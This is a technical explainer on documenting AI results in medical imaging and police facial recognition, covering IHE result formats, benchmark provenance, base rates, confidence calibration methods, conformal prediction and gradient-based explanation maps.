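IHE asks for explicit negative results, such as "clinical finding absent: pneumonia". A later reader can then tell an image in which the algorithm found nothing from one it never analysed. The reason for a missing result is harder to recover, because IHE keeps failed or unattempted analyses out of the result files and treats them as workflow information, which hospitals usually don't store for long after the task ends. A hospital that wants a log entry for every image would have to save the workflow entries separately.

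### What IHE left undecided

The specification includes a list of questions and answers, in which the answer to how algorithms should encode confidence in a result is "Don't know". A later entry explains that doctors want confidence values but that nobody has defined the terms clearly. Some users also read a finely graded score too literally, so one approach was to show only "certain" or "uncertain". DICOM has a code for "certainty of finding", which several older templates use, but the 0.93 has no agreed meaning in this format, and two suppliers may store different things under similar names. The term "threshold" can also be ambiguous. IHE notes that a model may have an internal threshold, perhaps fixed as part of its regulatory approval, while the hospital sets another for what appears on the screen. A record needs both thresholds, because either can keep a finding from being shown.

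IHE required display systems to support the file type that holds saliency maps because such maps were so common, but it did not require algorithms to produce them. In entry 38, IHE considered whether the specification should clarify the difference between a saliency map and a segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. It decided that this was no real problem in its specification, and nobody had sent comments. The same entry mentions that recent research had "cast doubt on the usefulness of saliency maps", but IHE did not act on this. The format therefore provides a standard way to store and display a map, without any judgement on whether the map is faithful or useful.

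IHE also declared the training, provenance and validation of a model out of scope. It decided against storing an algorithm's approval status in each result, because a result should identify the algorithm and other sources should give its current status. This is sensible, since an approval can change after the tool has analysed an image, but it works only if the identifier is precise enough to find the right entry elsewhere. IHE also left the radiologist's verdict out of scope, although it called it "really important". Slides by Kämmerer (2026), in *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports*, now list a separate IHE profile for assessing AI results.

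### The Assess-AI registry

Records from many hospitals can reveal problems that a single hospital would miss. The American College of Radiology collects such data in a registry called Assess-AI, which monitors how algorithms perform in practice. Bialecki (2024), in *Assess-AI Ingest Specification*, sets ten fields as the minimum for each result:

- patient identifier, accession number (the number of the examination) and study date
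- result indicator, such as "presence" or "size", and the AI result itself
- manufacturer, model, software version and platform
- inference date, the day on which the analysis started

The software version has to be the one that ran the analysis, not the one the hospital has when it submits the data. Hospitals can add details such as age, sex, race and type of scan, which allow comparisons between groups of patients. They also submit the text of the radiologist's report, so the registry can compare it with the algorithm's output. The software replaces patient and examination numbers before the data leave the hospital.

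The required and optional fields include no separate entry for a score, threshold or hash. Suppose one hospital runs the X-ray tool with a threshold of 0.50 and another with 0.40, and both submit "2.3.1". The second hospital will probably have more false alarms. The registry would show a difference between the hospitals, but its staff could not tell from these fields that the threshold had caused it.

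### Where a test result comes from

A performance figure needs its own documentation, here called benchmark provenance. A test of police software by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is a good example. The software performs live facial recognition, which compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist and raises an alert when a comparison scores above a threshold. The table arranges details from the test report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the fields that a decision record should cite.

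| Field | Entry in the NPL test |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Corsight Live Facial Recognition, version Apollo 4 |
| Test data | The Metropolitan Police's Equitability Study Dataset of 2022: videos of 401 recruited people walking through crowds, and about 180,000 custody photographs |
| Settings | Match threshold 55; watchlist of 18,000 images |
| Share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognised | 89% |
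| Share of people not on the watchlist who caused an alert | 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700 |
| Results by group | Recognition from 86% (white males) to 94% (Black males); difference not statistically significant |
| Results by place and day | Recognition from 84% (one day in Oxford Street) to 93% (one day at Piccadilly Circus); difference significant |
| Tester and client | NPL, for the National Biometric Function and the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser |
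| Date | March 2026 |

If any of these entries is missing, the 89% figure becomes hard to use. The threshold matters most for fairness. NPL considered the same software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. At 50, false alerts differed significantly between groups, and the worst-affected group had a false alert rate above 1 in 1,000.

The size of the watchlist matters too, because each additional photograph adds another chance of a false match. NPL ran the test with 180,000 photographs and scaled the false-alert rate down in proportion, which gives 1 in 5,700 for 18,000 photographs and 1 in 57,000 for 1,800. These rates are rough, because at a threshold of 55 only three of the recruited people caused a false alert even with all 180,000 photographs. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between groups is weak evidence that no difference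 exists.

When developers test their own model, the provenance also needs to include the split, which states which images they used for training, for choosing settings such as the threshold, and for the final test. If X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and test images, the model may do well because it was trained on that patient's anatomy. A test on patients from another hospital is harder and more informative.

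A dataset, like a model, can change after a test. C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, recommends in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* storing a dataset's hash so that users can verify that nobody has modified the dataset. The hash should cover the labels, since they change when annotators correct mistakes.

Corrected labels can change a score without any change to the model. Suppose version 2.3.1 finds 85 of the 100 nodules in a test set, a sensitivity of 0.85. A panel then reviews the 15 misses and decides that 5 of them were blood vessels that an annotator had mistaken for nodules. The tool has now found 85 of 95 nodules, a sensitivity of 0.89. The score can also change if a second annotator moves an outline to fit a nodule better, because a predicted box that failed at a strict IoU threshold may then pass.

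This has happened with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that researchers have used for years to compare detectors. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) corrected imprecise outlines, missing objects and wrong labels, then tested fifty detectors again. Models that drew sharper outlines scored higher on the corrected version, because they had lost points on the old one where their outlines were more exact than the annotators'. A COCO score is therefore incomplete without the version of the annotations.

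### When the tested version is not the one in use

Essex Police use facial recognition software from the company Corsight, but a threshold they planned to use came from a test of different software. In an assessment of how the technology might affect different groups, the force planned to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equitable. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out the mismatch, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. NPL had obtained the figure for NEC's Neoface V4, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Computer Weekly also reported that Essex does not use the NEC algorithm.

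The same threshold can be stricter or laxer with a different model, as the earlier example with doubled logits showed. A setting of 0.6 that was reasonable with NEC's software could have been too strict or too lax with Corsight's.

The assessment also cited tests of Corsight's own software, but they dated from 2022. According to Computer Weekly, the assessment referred to a June 2022 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of an algorithm named Corsight_003. In the assessment, Essex Police (2026) list July 2022 test results that the supplier provided during procurement. The force began regular deployments in August 2024, so a reader would need a version identifier to know whether the results still applied.

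University of Cambridge researchers later recruited nearly 200 people to test Essex Police's system during a deployment. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reported that the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and recognised Black people more often than others. The force paused its deployments and later said it believed an algorithm update had corrected the problem. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains the Cambridge and NPL results and why the force chose 55 as the threshold. The force writes that the supplier has made improvements since the Cambridge study and is working on more, but it does not name a version, so a reader cannot tell whether Cambridge, NPL and the officers on the street all used the same software. The update might partly explain why the system recognised half of the people in one test and 89% in another,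 but so might the different participants, places and settings.

The missing details also make later results hard to interpret. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relayed a company announcement that the system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. At NPL's rate of 1 in 5,700, about 62 false alerts would be expected, or about six even with a watchlist of 1,800. The newer software may be better, the watchlists may be shorter, or the company may count false matches differently from NPL. An outsider could check these possibilities given the identifier, the settings and the definition of a false match.

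The opposite was done for the search system of the UK's Police National Database, which runs version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that NPL tested version 5.5 because it was the one in use, although version 5.9 was already available when the results came out. The results were worrying, but they applied to the searches that police were running, which results for version 5.9 would not have done until the police installed it.

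Software can automatically check whether the model identifier in the decision record matches the one in the test report. If they differ, it marks the test evidence as belonging to another version, and the two manifests show what changed. New weights or a new threshold would justify another test, but a new label font would hardly be reason for one.

### Why a test score is not the chance that a decision is right

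Test results are often misunderstood even when the tested and deployed versions match exactly. Suppose an independent test of version 2.3.1 found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 (both invented). Sensitivity is the share of patients with a nodule whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it does not flag. But a radiologist who sees "nodule present" wants to know what share of flagged patients have a nodule. That share also depends on how common nodules are among the patients (the prevalence).

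The table compares 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where half have a nodule, with 1,000 in a screening programme, where 2% do.

| | Clinic, 50% with a nodule | Screening, 2% with a nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a nodule | 500 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of them) | 450 | 18 |
| Patients without a nodule | 500 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged (5% of them) | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flagged patients with a nodule | 450 / 475 = 95% | 18 / 67 = 27% |
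| Share of all patients whom the tool judged correctly | 925 / 1,000 = 92.5% | 949 / 1,000 = 94.9% |

The tool and its error rates are the same in both places. At the clinic a positive result is almost always right, while in screening it is wrong nearly three times out of four, because when nearly everyone is healthy, even a few false alarms per hundred healthy patients outnumber the correct positive results. The last row can mislead, because the share of correct judgements is higher in screening even though a positive result is much less reliable there. Negative results are very reliable in screening, where only 2 of the 933 patients the tool does not flag have a nodule.

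The general formula, with p for the prevalence, is:

share of positives that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same calculation applies to facial recognition, where the people sought are rare. Using NPL's figures of 89% for correct recognition and 1 in 5,700 for false alerts, a system scanning a crowd of 10,000 with one person on the watchlist will produce on average 0.89 correct alerts and about 1.75 false ones, so about 34% of alerts will be right. With ten such people in the crowd, the share rises to about 84%.

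Detectors need a metric other than specificity, which has no natural definition for boxes because an image contains countless places without a nodule. Testers commonly report precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, but this figure holds only for the mix of images in the test. If half of the test X-rays have a nodule, precision will be higher than in screening, where nodules are rarer. The provenance should therefore include the prevalence of nodules in the test data, so that a hospital can compare it with its own.

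The formula also gives a single figure for all positives. In the screening programme, the 27% is an average over everyone above the threshold of 0.50, whether they scored 0.51 or 0.99. Among patients who scored 0.93, the share with a nodule may be much higher than 27%, but sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold are not enough to calculate how much higher.

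## Attaching a calibrated confidence value

A tester needs other cases with similar scores and known answers to find out how often decisions with a score of 0.93 are right. Calibration uses such cases to correct a model's scores, so that decisions with a value of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a classifier by a condition that must hold for every value p between 0 and 1:

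P(predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this exactly, because few decisions share precisely the same score. Testers therefore sort decisions into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

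ECE = sum over bins of (decisions in the bin / all decisions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table works this out for 200 invented decisions.

| Average confidence | Decisions | Accuracy | Gap | Share of decisions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
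| All | 200 | | | ECE = 0.065 |

On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. It is overconfident, since its confidence is higher than its accuracy wherever the two differ.

Some of this could be chance. If the true accuracy in the middle bin were 0.75, the observed accuracy of 60 decisions would typically vary by about 0.06 from test to test, so chance could explain a gap of 0.05. In the top bin, the typical variation would be only about 0.02, so a gap of 0.10 is hard to explain by chance.

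ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose the top bin held 50 decisions at 0.91, all correct, and 50 at 0.99, of which 45 were correct. The average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.95, so the bin would add nothing to the ECE, although each group is off by 0.09. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) lists this sensitivity among the known flaws of such estimates and replaces the bins with a smooth average over decisions with similar scores. Anyone who reports an ECE should at least state the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 in their tests.

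A low ECE does not make a model useful. If 2% of the patients in a screening programme have a nodule, a tool that gives every patient a 2% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish patients who have a nodule from those who don't. The test evidence should therefore include sensitivity and specificity as well as the ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The highest ECE for an image classifier was 16.5%, from a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an older and much smaller network, had an ECE of 4.9% on the same photographs.

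The likely reason is how developers train classifiers. Training lowers a penalty that depends on the score of the correct label. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the penalty further only by raising the network's scores. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the same penalty, measured on those images, rose because the scores had become less reliable as probabilities. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

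Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With two labels, this is the same as dividing the difference between the logits. The difference for the invented X-ray is 2.6:

- without scaling: 1 / (1 + e^(−2.6)) = 0.93
- with T = 1.8: 2.6 / 1.8 = 1.44, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.44)) = 0.81

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence in the predicted label, and one below 1 raises it. The label with the largest logit stays the same, so the accuracy does not change.

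To find the temperature, the supplier runs the model once on labelled images that were not used in training. An optimiser then searches for the value of T with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(score of the correct label). If "nodule present" is correct, the X-ray adds 0.07 to the sum at T = 1 and 0.21 at T = 1.8. If it is wrong, the X-ray adds 2.67 at T = 1 but only 1.66 at T = 1.8. The higher temperature therefore increases the sum by 0.14 for each correct decision of this kind and reduces it by about 1 for each wrong one, so it lowers the total if more than about 12% of such decisions are wrong.

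Suppose the supplier fits T = 1.8 in this way and applies it to the 200 decisions in the table. The three confidence values fall from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.837, 0.648 and 0.528, and the ECE falls from 0.065 to about 0.027. The middle group is now slightly underconfident, because its confidence of 0.648 is below its accuracy of 0.70. A single temperature cannot correct each range of scores separately.

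Temperature scaling still works well in practice. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%. With 100 classes, it has to fit about 10,000 parameters, and it overfitted the 5,000 images available for fitting them.

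The supplier must refit the temperature for every version of the model. The retrained network from the earlier example, with logits of 6.2 and 1.0, outputs the same label, but the difference between its logits is now 5.2. With the old temperature of 1.8, the image's confidence value would be 0.95 instead of 0.81. The new version would need a temperature of 3.6 to give the same result. New weights rarely change all logits by the same factor, so the supplier cannot calculate the new temperature from the old one. A change in preprocessing also requires a new fit.

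Fitting the temperature takes a fraction of a second, according to Guo and colleagues. The labelled images it requires are harder to obtain, because the developers must not have used them for training. A model is right unusually often on its own training images, so a temperature fitted on them would leave it overconfident on new patients. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) gives the same warning for detectors.

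### What a correct box is

Unlike a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong, a detector's box almost never matches an annotator's exactly, so whether it counts as correct depends on the IoU threshold. If many boxes pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.75, a raw score of 0.88 needs a lower calibrated value at 0.75 than at 0.5.

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, measured this effect in a Faster R-CNN detector on the everyday photographs of COCO. The same scores were off by an average of 19.2 percentage points when a box needed an IoU of 0.6 to count as correct, and by 32.5 points when it needed 0.75.

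Precision takes the place of accuracy because, as with specificity, nobody can count the places where a detector was right to draw no box. Nor can a tester calibrate scores against the share of real objects that the detector found, because a missed object has no score. For a calibrated detector, about 90 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) follows from this:

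D-ECE = sum over bins of (boxes in the bin / all boxes) × |precision − average score|

### Position and size of the box

Küppers and colleagues found that the calibration error also depends on a box's position and size. For the detector R-FCN, the error grew towards the edges of the image. They point out that this matters in traffic, where a pedestrian stepping into the road often first appears at the edge of the image.

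An average can hide calibration errors that depend on a box's position. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with a score of 0.80, half near the centre of the image and half near the edge. If 45 of the 50 boxes near the centre and 35 of the 50 near the edge are correct, then 80 of 100 are correct overall and the D-ECE is zero. But the score is 0.10 too low in the centre and 0.10 too high near the edge, and no correction that uses only the score can fix both.

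Küppers and colleagues therefore use bins for position and size as well as for the score, and they fit calibrators that take the box into account. This made the greatest difference for a detector called SSD. Its error, measured with bins for score, width and height, was 11.4 points before calibration. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the precision in its bin, only reduced the error to 10.7 when it used the score alone. A calibrator that also used the width and height reduced it to 4.7.

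The extra detail requires more data. Dividing score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five bins each gives 3,125 combined bins, many of which will be nearly empty. Using all five quantities, Küppers and colleagues got better results from smooth formulas with few parameters than from bins. A hospital with a few hundred annotated nodules could probably only compare large nodules with small ones, or the centre of the lung with its border.

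The steps after the network also affect calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that post-processing changed Faster R-CNN's scores from too low to too high. A supplier should therefore fit the calibrator on the boxes that users would see, with the same reporting threshold and limit for removing duplicates.

### Including the quality of the overlap

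D-ECE treats every box above the IoU threshold as equally good. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced localization-aware ECE (LaECE) to change this. It compares the average score in each bin with the precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

LaECE for one class = sum over bins of (boxes in the bin / all boxes of the class) × |precision × average IoU − average score|

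The final figure is the average over all classes, so a common class such as "person" cannot dominate it.

Suppose a detector outputs 50 boxes with an average score of 0.88, and the 40 correct ones have an average IoU of 0.75. The precision is 0.80, so the gap under D-ECE is 0.08. Under LaECE, the target is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the gap is 0.28. The calibrated value for the same boxes is therefore 0.80 under D-ECE and 0.60 under LaECE. A reader who sees only "confidence 0.60" cannot tell whether 40% of such boxes are false alarms or most of them mark a real nodule but fit it loosely.

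Both measures leave out missed objects. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (Conde, Lopes and Premebida, 2023) proposes alternatives that include them. One adds (1 − score)² for each correct box, score² for each false one and 1 for each missed object. If box A is correct and candidate C was a real nodule that the tool did not report, A adds 0.12² = 0.0144 and C adds 1. This penalizes the miss heavily, but the total no longer measures calibration alone, because correcting the reported scores cannot reduce the 1 that C adds. Separate figures for calibration and for the share of missed nodules are easier to interpret.

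### Criticism of the measures

Developers can calibrate a detector after training, as with temperature scaling, or change the training so that the detector produces better-calibrated scores. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, changed the training and reported lower calibration errors than several other methods on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that the usual way of comparing methods is unfair to calibration after training.

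Kuzucu and colleagues object mainly to the images used to fit calibrators. Researchers commonly tested a detector on COCO but fitted the calibrator on Objects365, a different image dataset. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with the detector Deformable DETR and isotonic regression, a calibrator that maps raw scores to calibrated ones using a step function that never decreases.

| Method | Images used to fit the calibrator | D-ECE on COCO, in percentage points |
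|---|---|---|
| No calibration | None | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR, which changes the training | None | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 |

The same simple method did much better than Cal-DETR with the right images, but worse than no calibration with the wrong ones. A calibrator from another hospital could therefore make the X-ray tool's raw scores less reliable.

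Kuzucu and colleagues also found that the baseline detector had received too little training on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. With longer training and larger images, the baseline's D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9 and Cal-DETR's fell from 8.4 to 4.0, so Cal-DETR's special training no longer gave it an advantage.

D-ECE also depends on the score threshold. Researchers usually calculate D-ECE only for boxes that score above 0.30, but they measure accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes of each image, so the two figures describe different sets of boxes. In a comparison of five detectors on COCO, the one with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 had the best at 0.70. A test report should therefore give the D-ECE at the threshold that the hospital uses.

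Kuzucu and colleagues' last objection is that D-ECE can be perfect even when scores don't reflect how well the boxes fit. In their example, two boxes around cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, D-ECE is lowest if the first box scores 1 and the second 0, although the second box also found a car. LaECE also ignores differences in fit below the threshold. They propose LaECE0, which drops the threshold and measures how closely the score matches the IoU. Isotonic regression lowered this error for all 14 detectors they tested, from between 10.6 and 34.4 points to between 6.7 and 8.9.

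No calibrator was best on every measure. Isotonic regression fitted for D-ECE reduced D-ECE from 12.8 to 1.3 but raised LaECE from 13.2 to 15.7. When fitted for LaECE, it reduced LaECE to 8.9 but D-ECE only to 10.2. The choice should depend on how the confidence value will be used. A radiologist mostly wants to know whether there is a nodule, so the share of correct boxes at a stated IoU is easier to use. Software that steers a robot arm towards an object may need the expected overlap.

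IoU is a poor test for very small objects. A box two pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.90 with the true box if both are 40 by 40 pixels, but only 0.50 if both are 6 by 6. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, accepts Kuzucu and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression beats Cal-DETR. But it argues that rescaling the scores afterwards cannot help if the definition of a correct box was already wrong during training, and it replaces IoU with a measure that depends less on size. The same problem could arise with nodules only a few pixels wide, where two radiologists might draw outlines with a low IoU.

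### Conformal label sets

Instead of a number, conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, even one with badly calibrated scores, though poor scores lead to larger sets. The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Collect images with known labels that played no part in training or in fitting the temperature, here 99 X-rays.
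2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the score of its true label. A large value means that the model gave the truth little support.
3. Sort the 99 values from small to large and take the 90th. In general, for n images and a rate of 1 − α, take the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than that value.

Suppose the 90th value is 0.60 (all numbers here are invented). A label then needs a score of at least 0.40. The X-ray has calibrated scores of 0.81 for "nodule present" and 0.19 for "no nodule", so the set contains only "nodule present". If the hospital asks for 95%, it has to use the 95th value, say 0.83. A label then needs a score of only 0.17, so the set contains both labels and no longer indicates whether a nodule is present.

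The rule works because the new X-ray's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, provided the X-ray comes from the same source as the other 99. It falls among the first 90 in 90% of cases, and then the set contains the true label. This holds regardless of how the network works.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases and does not extend to each individual patient. For example, 100 of 1,000 patients may have a nodule. If the sets contain the true label for 855 of the 900 healthy patients but only 45 of the 100 with a nodule, they are right for 900 of the 1,000, which meets a 90% guarantee. Yet 55 of the 100 patients with a nodule, for whom an error matters most, would have received a set without the correct label.

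A supplier can reduce this problem by calculating separate limits from X-rays with and without a nodule. The 90% then holds within each group, but only as an average, so the rate may be lower for small nodules than for large ones. The 90% also doesn't mean that 90% of patients with the set "nodule present" have a nodule, for the same reason that sensitivity doesn't give the share of positive results that are correct. The calibrated 0.81 is also an average, taken over images with similar scores, and a heavy smoker and a healthy teenager in that group can have very different chances of a real nodule.

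### Conformal boxes

Some detectors estimate how uncertain the borders of a box are, but those estimates need checking too. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, found that common detectors tend to be miscalibrated in their estimates of position as well as in their class scores. A conformal method can instead enlarge each box by a margin learned from past errors:

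1. Take 99 X-rays with one nodule each, in which the detector found the nodule, and pair its box with the radiologist's outline.
2. For each pair, measure how far each of the four borders would have to move outwards for the box to contain the outline. Record the largest of the four distances, or 0 if the outline is already inside.
3. Sort the 99 distances and take the 90th, say 6 pixels.
4. Move all four borders of every new box outwards by 6 pixels.

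Box A, from (10,10) to (50,50), expands to (4,4) to (56,56), which increases its area by 69%, from 1,600 to 2,704. If the radiologist's outline is at B, which extends to 60, the enlarged box is still too small. This would be one of the failures that the method allows in 10% of cases.

Using the largest of the four distances matters because, if the supplier calculated a separate 90% margin for each border, each could fail in a different 10% of images, and as few as 60% of the boxes might contain the whole nodule. In images with several nodules, the supplier can use the largest distance in the whole image, because nodules in the same patient are not independent cases.

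The margin applies only to nodules that the detector found. If the detector finds 85 of 100 nodules and the enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, only about 76 of the 100 lie inside a box. No margin helps with candidate C, which was never reported as a box. The record should therefore describe the 90% as the rate for detected nodules and give the share of missed nodules separately.

### When the data change

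Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new images resemble those used for fitting. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a change in how technicians take the images can break this assumption. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

Even a change in how common nodules are can make the calibrated value wrong. Suppose half of the X-rays used to fit the temperature showed a nodule, but only one in ten does at another hospital. If images with and without nodules otherwise look the same in both places, the odds corresponding to 0.81 fall to a ninth, from about 4.24 to 0.47. The calibrated value should then be 0.47 / 1.47, or 0.32. A hospital that knows what share of its X-rays show nodules can make this correction without retraining the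 model. A new scanner is harder to correct for because it can change the scores in unpredictable ways.

Conformal sets also fail without warning. If 20% of the true labels score below the limit of 0.40 on images from a new scanner, the sets contain the true label in only 80% of cases, but the screen still shows "90%".

Kuzucu and colleagues tested how well calibrators work under such changes by fitting isotonic regression on ordinary photographs or street scenes and then applying it to altered or different images. The table gives LaECE0 for Deformable DETR in percentage points.

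| Test images | Without calibration | With isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, same source as the fitting images | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| COCO with artificial damage, such as noise or blur | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| Photographs from another collection | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, same source as the fitting images | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes with artificial damage | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 18.5 | 10.0 |

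The calibrator still helped when the images were damaged or foggy. On photographs from another collection, it slightly increased the error, although a second measure, which compares each box's score with its IoU, improved from 35.8 to 33.3. Testing on images with added noise may therefore be a poor substitute for testing at a different hospital, where many things change at once.

These tests included two open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects that a user names in words. Isotonic regression reduced LaECE0 from 13.0 to 7.7 for GLIP and from 13.8 to 7.7 for Grounding DINO. But Kuzucu and colleagues tested both on COCO, whose 80 classes are everyday objects, and fitted a separate calibrator for each class. If a user types a new phrase, such as "chest tube", there are no past boxes to fit a calibrator on. The results support calibrated values for a fixed list of tested phrases. For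 any other phrase, the calibrated field should be left empty rather than filled with a value from another class. Changing the wording might also change the scores, so the record should contain the exact phrase. The tests also predate newer detectors such as YOLO26, whose users need to measure calibration themselves.

A hospital can check for changes by collecting the true labels for a sample of recent cases. Of 200 conformal sets with a 90% rate, about 180 should contain the true label. Chance typically moves this number by about 4, so 176 would be unremarkable but 165 would be a clear warning. The sample has to include images in which the tool found nothing. The radiologist's verdict is not always reliable, because she may have seen the tool's result first. Later scans or biopsies are better evidence, but they may take months to arrive and exist mainly for patients already suspected of having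 a nodule.

### Values to log

The table shows what the record could contain for the X-ray. All values are invented.

| Value | Label | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Calibrated score | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Meaning of the calibrated score | Share of such labels that are correct | Share of such boxes with the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Calibrator version | Temperature scaling, T = 1.8, with the hash of its file | Isotonic regression, with the hash of its file |
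| Origin of the calibrator | Model identifier, fitting images and date | Model identifier, fitting images and date |
| Threshold | 0.50, applied to the raw score | 0.50, applied to the raw score |
| Conformal result, if used | "Nodule present", at a rate of 90% | (4,4) to (56,56), at a rate of 90% for detected nodules |

The row on meaning gives the definition that IHE could not find for its confidence field. The threshold row has to state which score the threshold applies to, because with a threshold of 0.90, the tool would report the nodule if it used the raw score of 0.93 but not if it used the calibrated score of 0.81.

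The log must include the raw score even if users see only the calibrated one. Isotonic regression gives the same calibrated value to a range of raw scores, so a reviewer can't recover a raw score of 0.88 from a calibrated value of 0.74. With the raw score, a reviewer can apply a better calibrator years later and check whether the original value was misleading. The new result should go into a separate entry, because the radiologist saw 0.81 when she made her decision.

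## Explaining one image classification

A confidence value shows how often results like this one are right, but not which parts of the image led to the result. A supplier filling in the explanation field for the invented X-ray has to choose among methods that measure different things. Some calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Others cover parts of the image and run the model again. The resulting maps look alike, so a reader who doesn't know which method was used can easily misread the colours.

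The supplier also has to decide which number to explain. The score of 0.93 depends on the difference between the logits for the two labels. Suppose a collarbone raises both logits by 1. A map for the "nodule present" logit would highlight the collarbone, but a map for the score would not, because the difference between the logits stays the same.

### Gradients

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is the rate at which the score F changes with the brightness x of each pixel i:

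importance of pixel i = ∂F / ∂x_i

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a pixel has a gradient of 0.2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. Software calculates the gradients for all pixels together by working backwards from the score through the layers. This requires access to the model's weights, but only one forward and one backward pass. Some versions multiply each gradient by the pixel's brightness.

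A gradient describes only tiny changes, which can hide an important pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, a nodule may be so distinct that making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient would make its pixels look unimportant.

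### Integrated gradients and the baseline problem

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one:

1. Choose a baseline image that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black one.
2. Create a series of images that blend gradually from the baseline into the X-ray.
3. Calculate the gradients for each blended image and average them for every pixel.
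4. Multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between its brightness in the X-ray and in the baseline.

With x′ for the baseline and m for the number of blended images, this gives:

importance of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × sum of ∂F/∂x_i over the m images

In the one-input network, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which equals the change in output.

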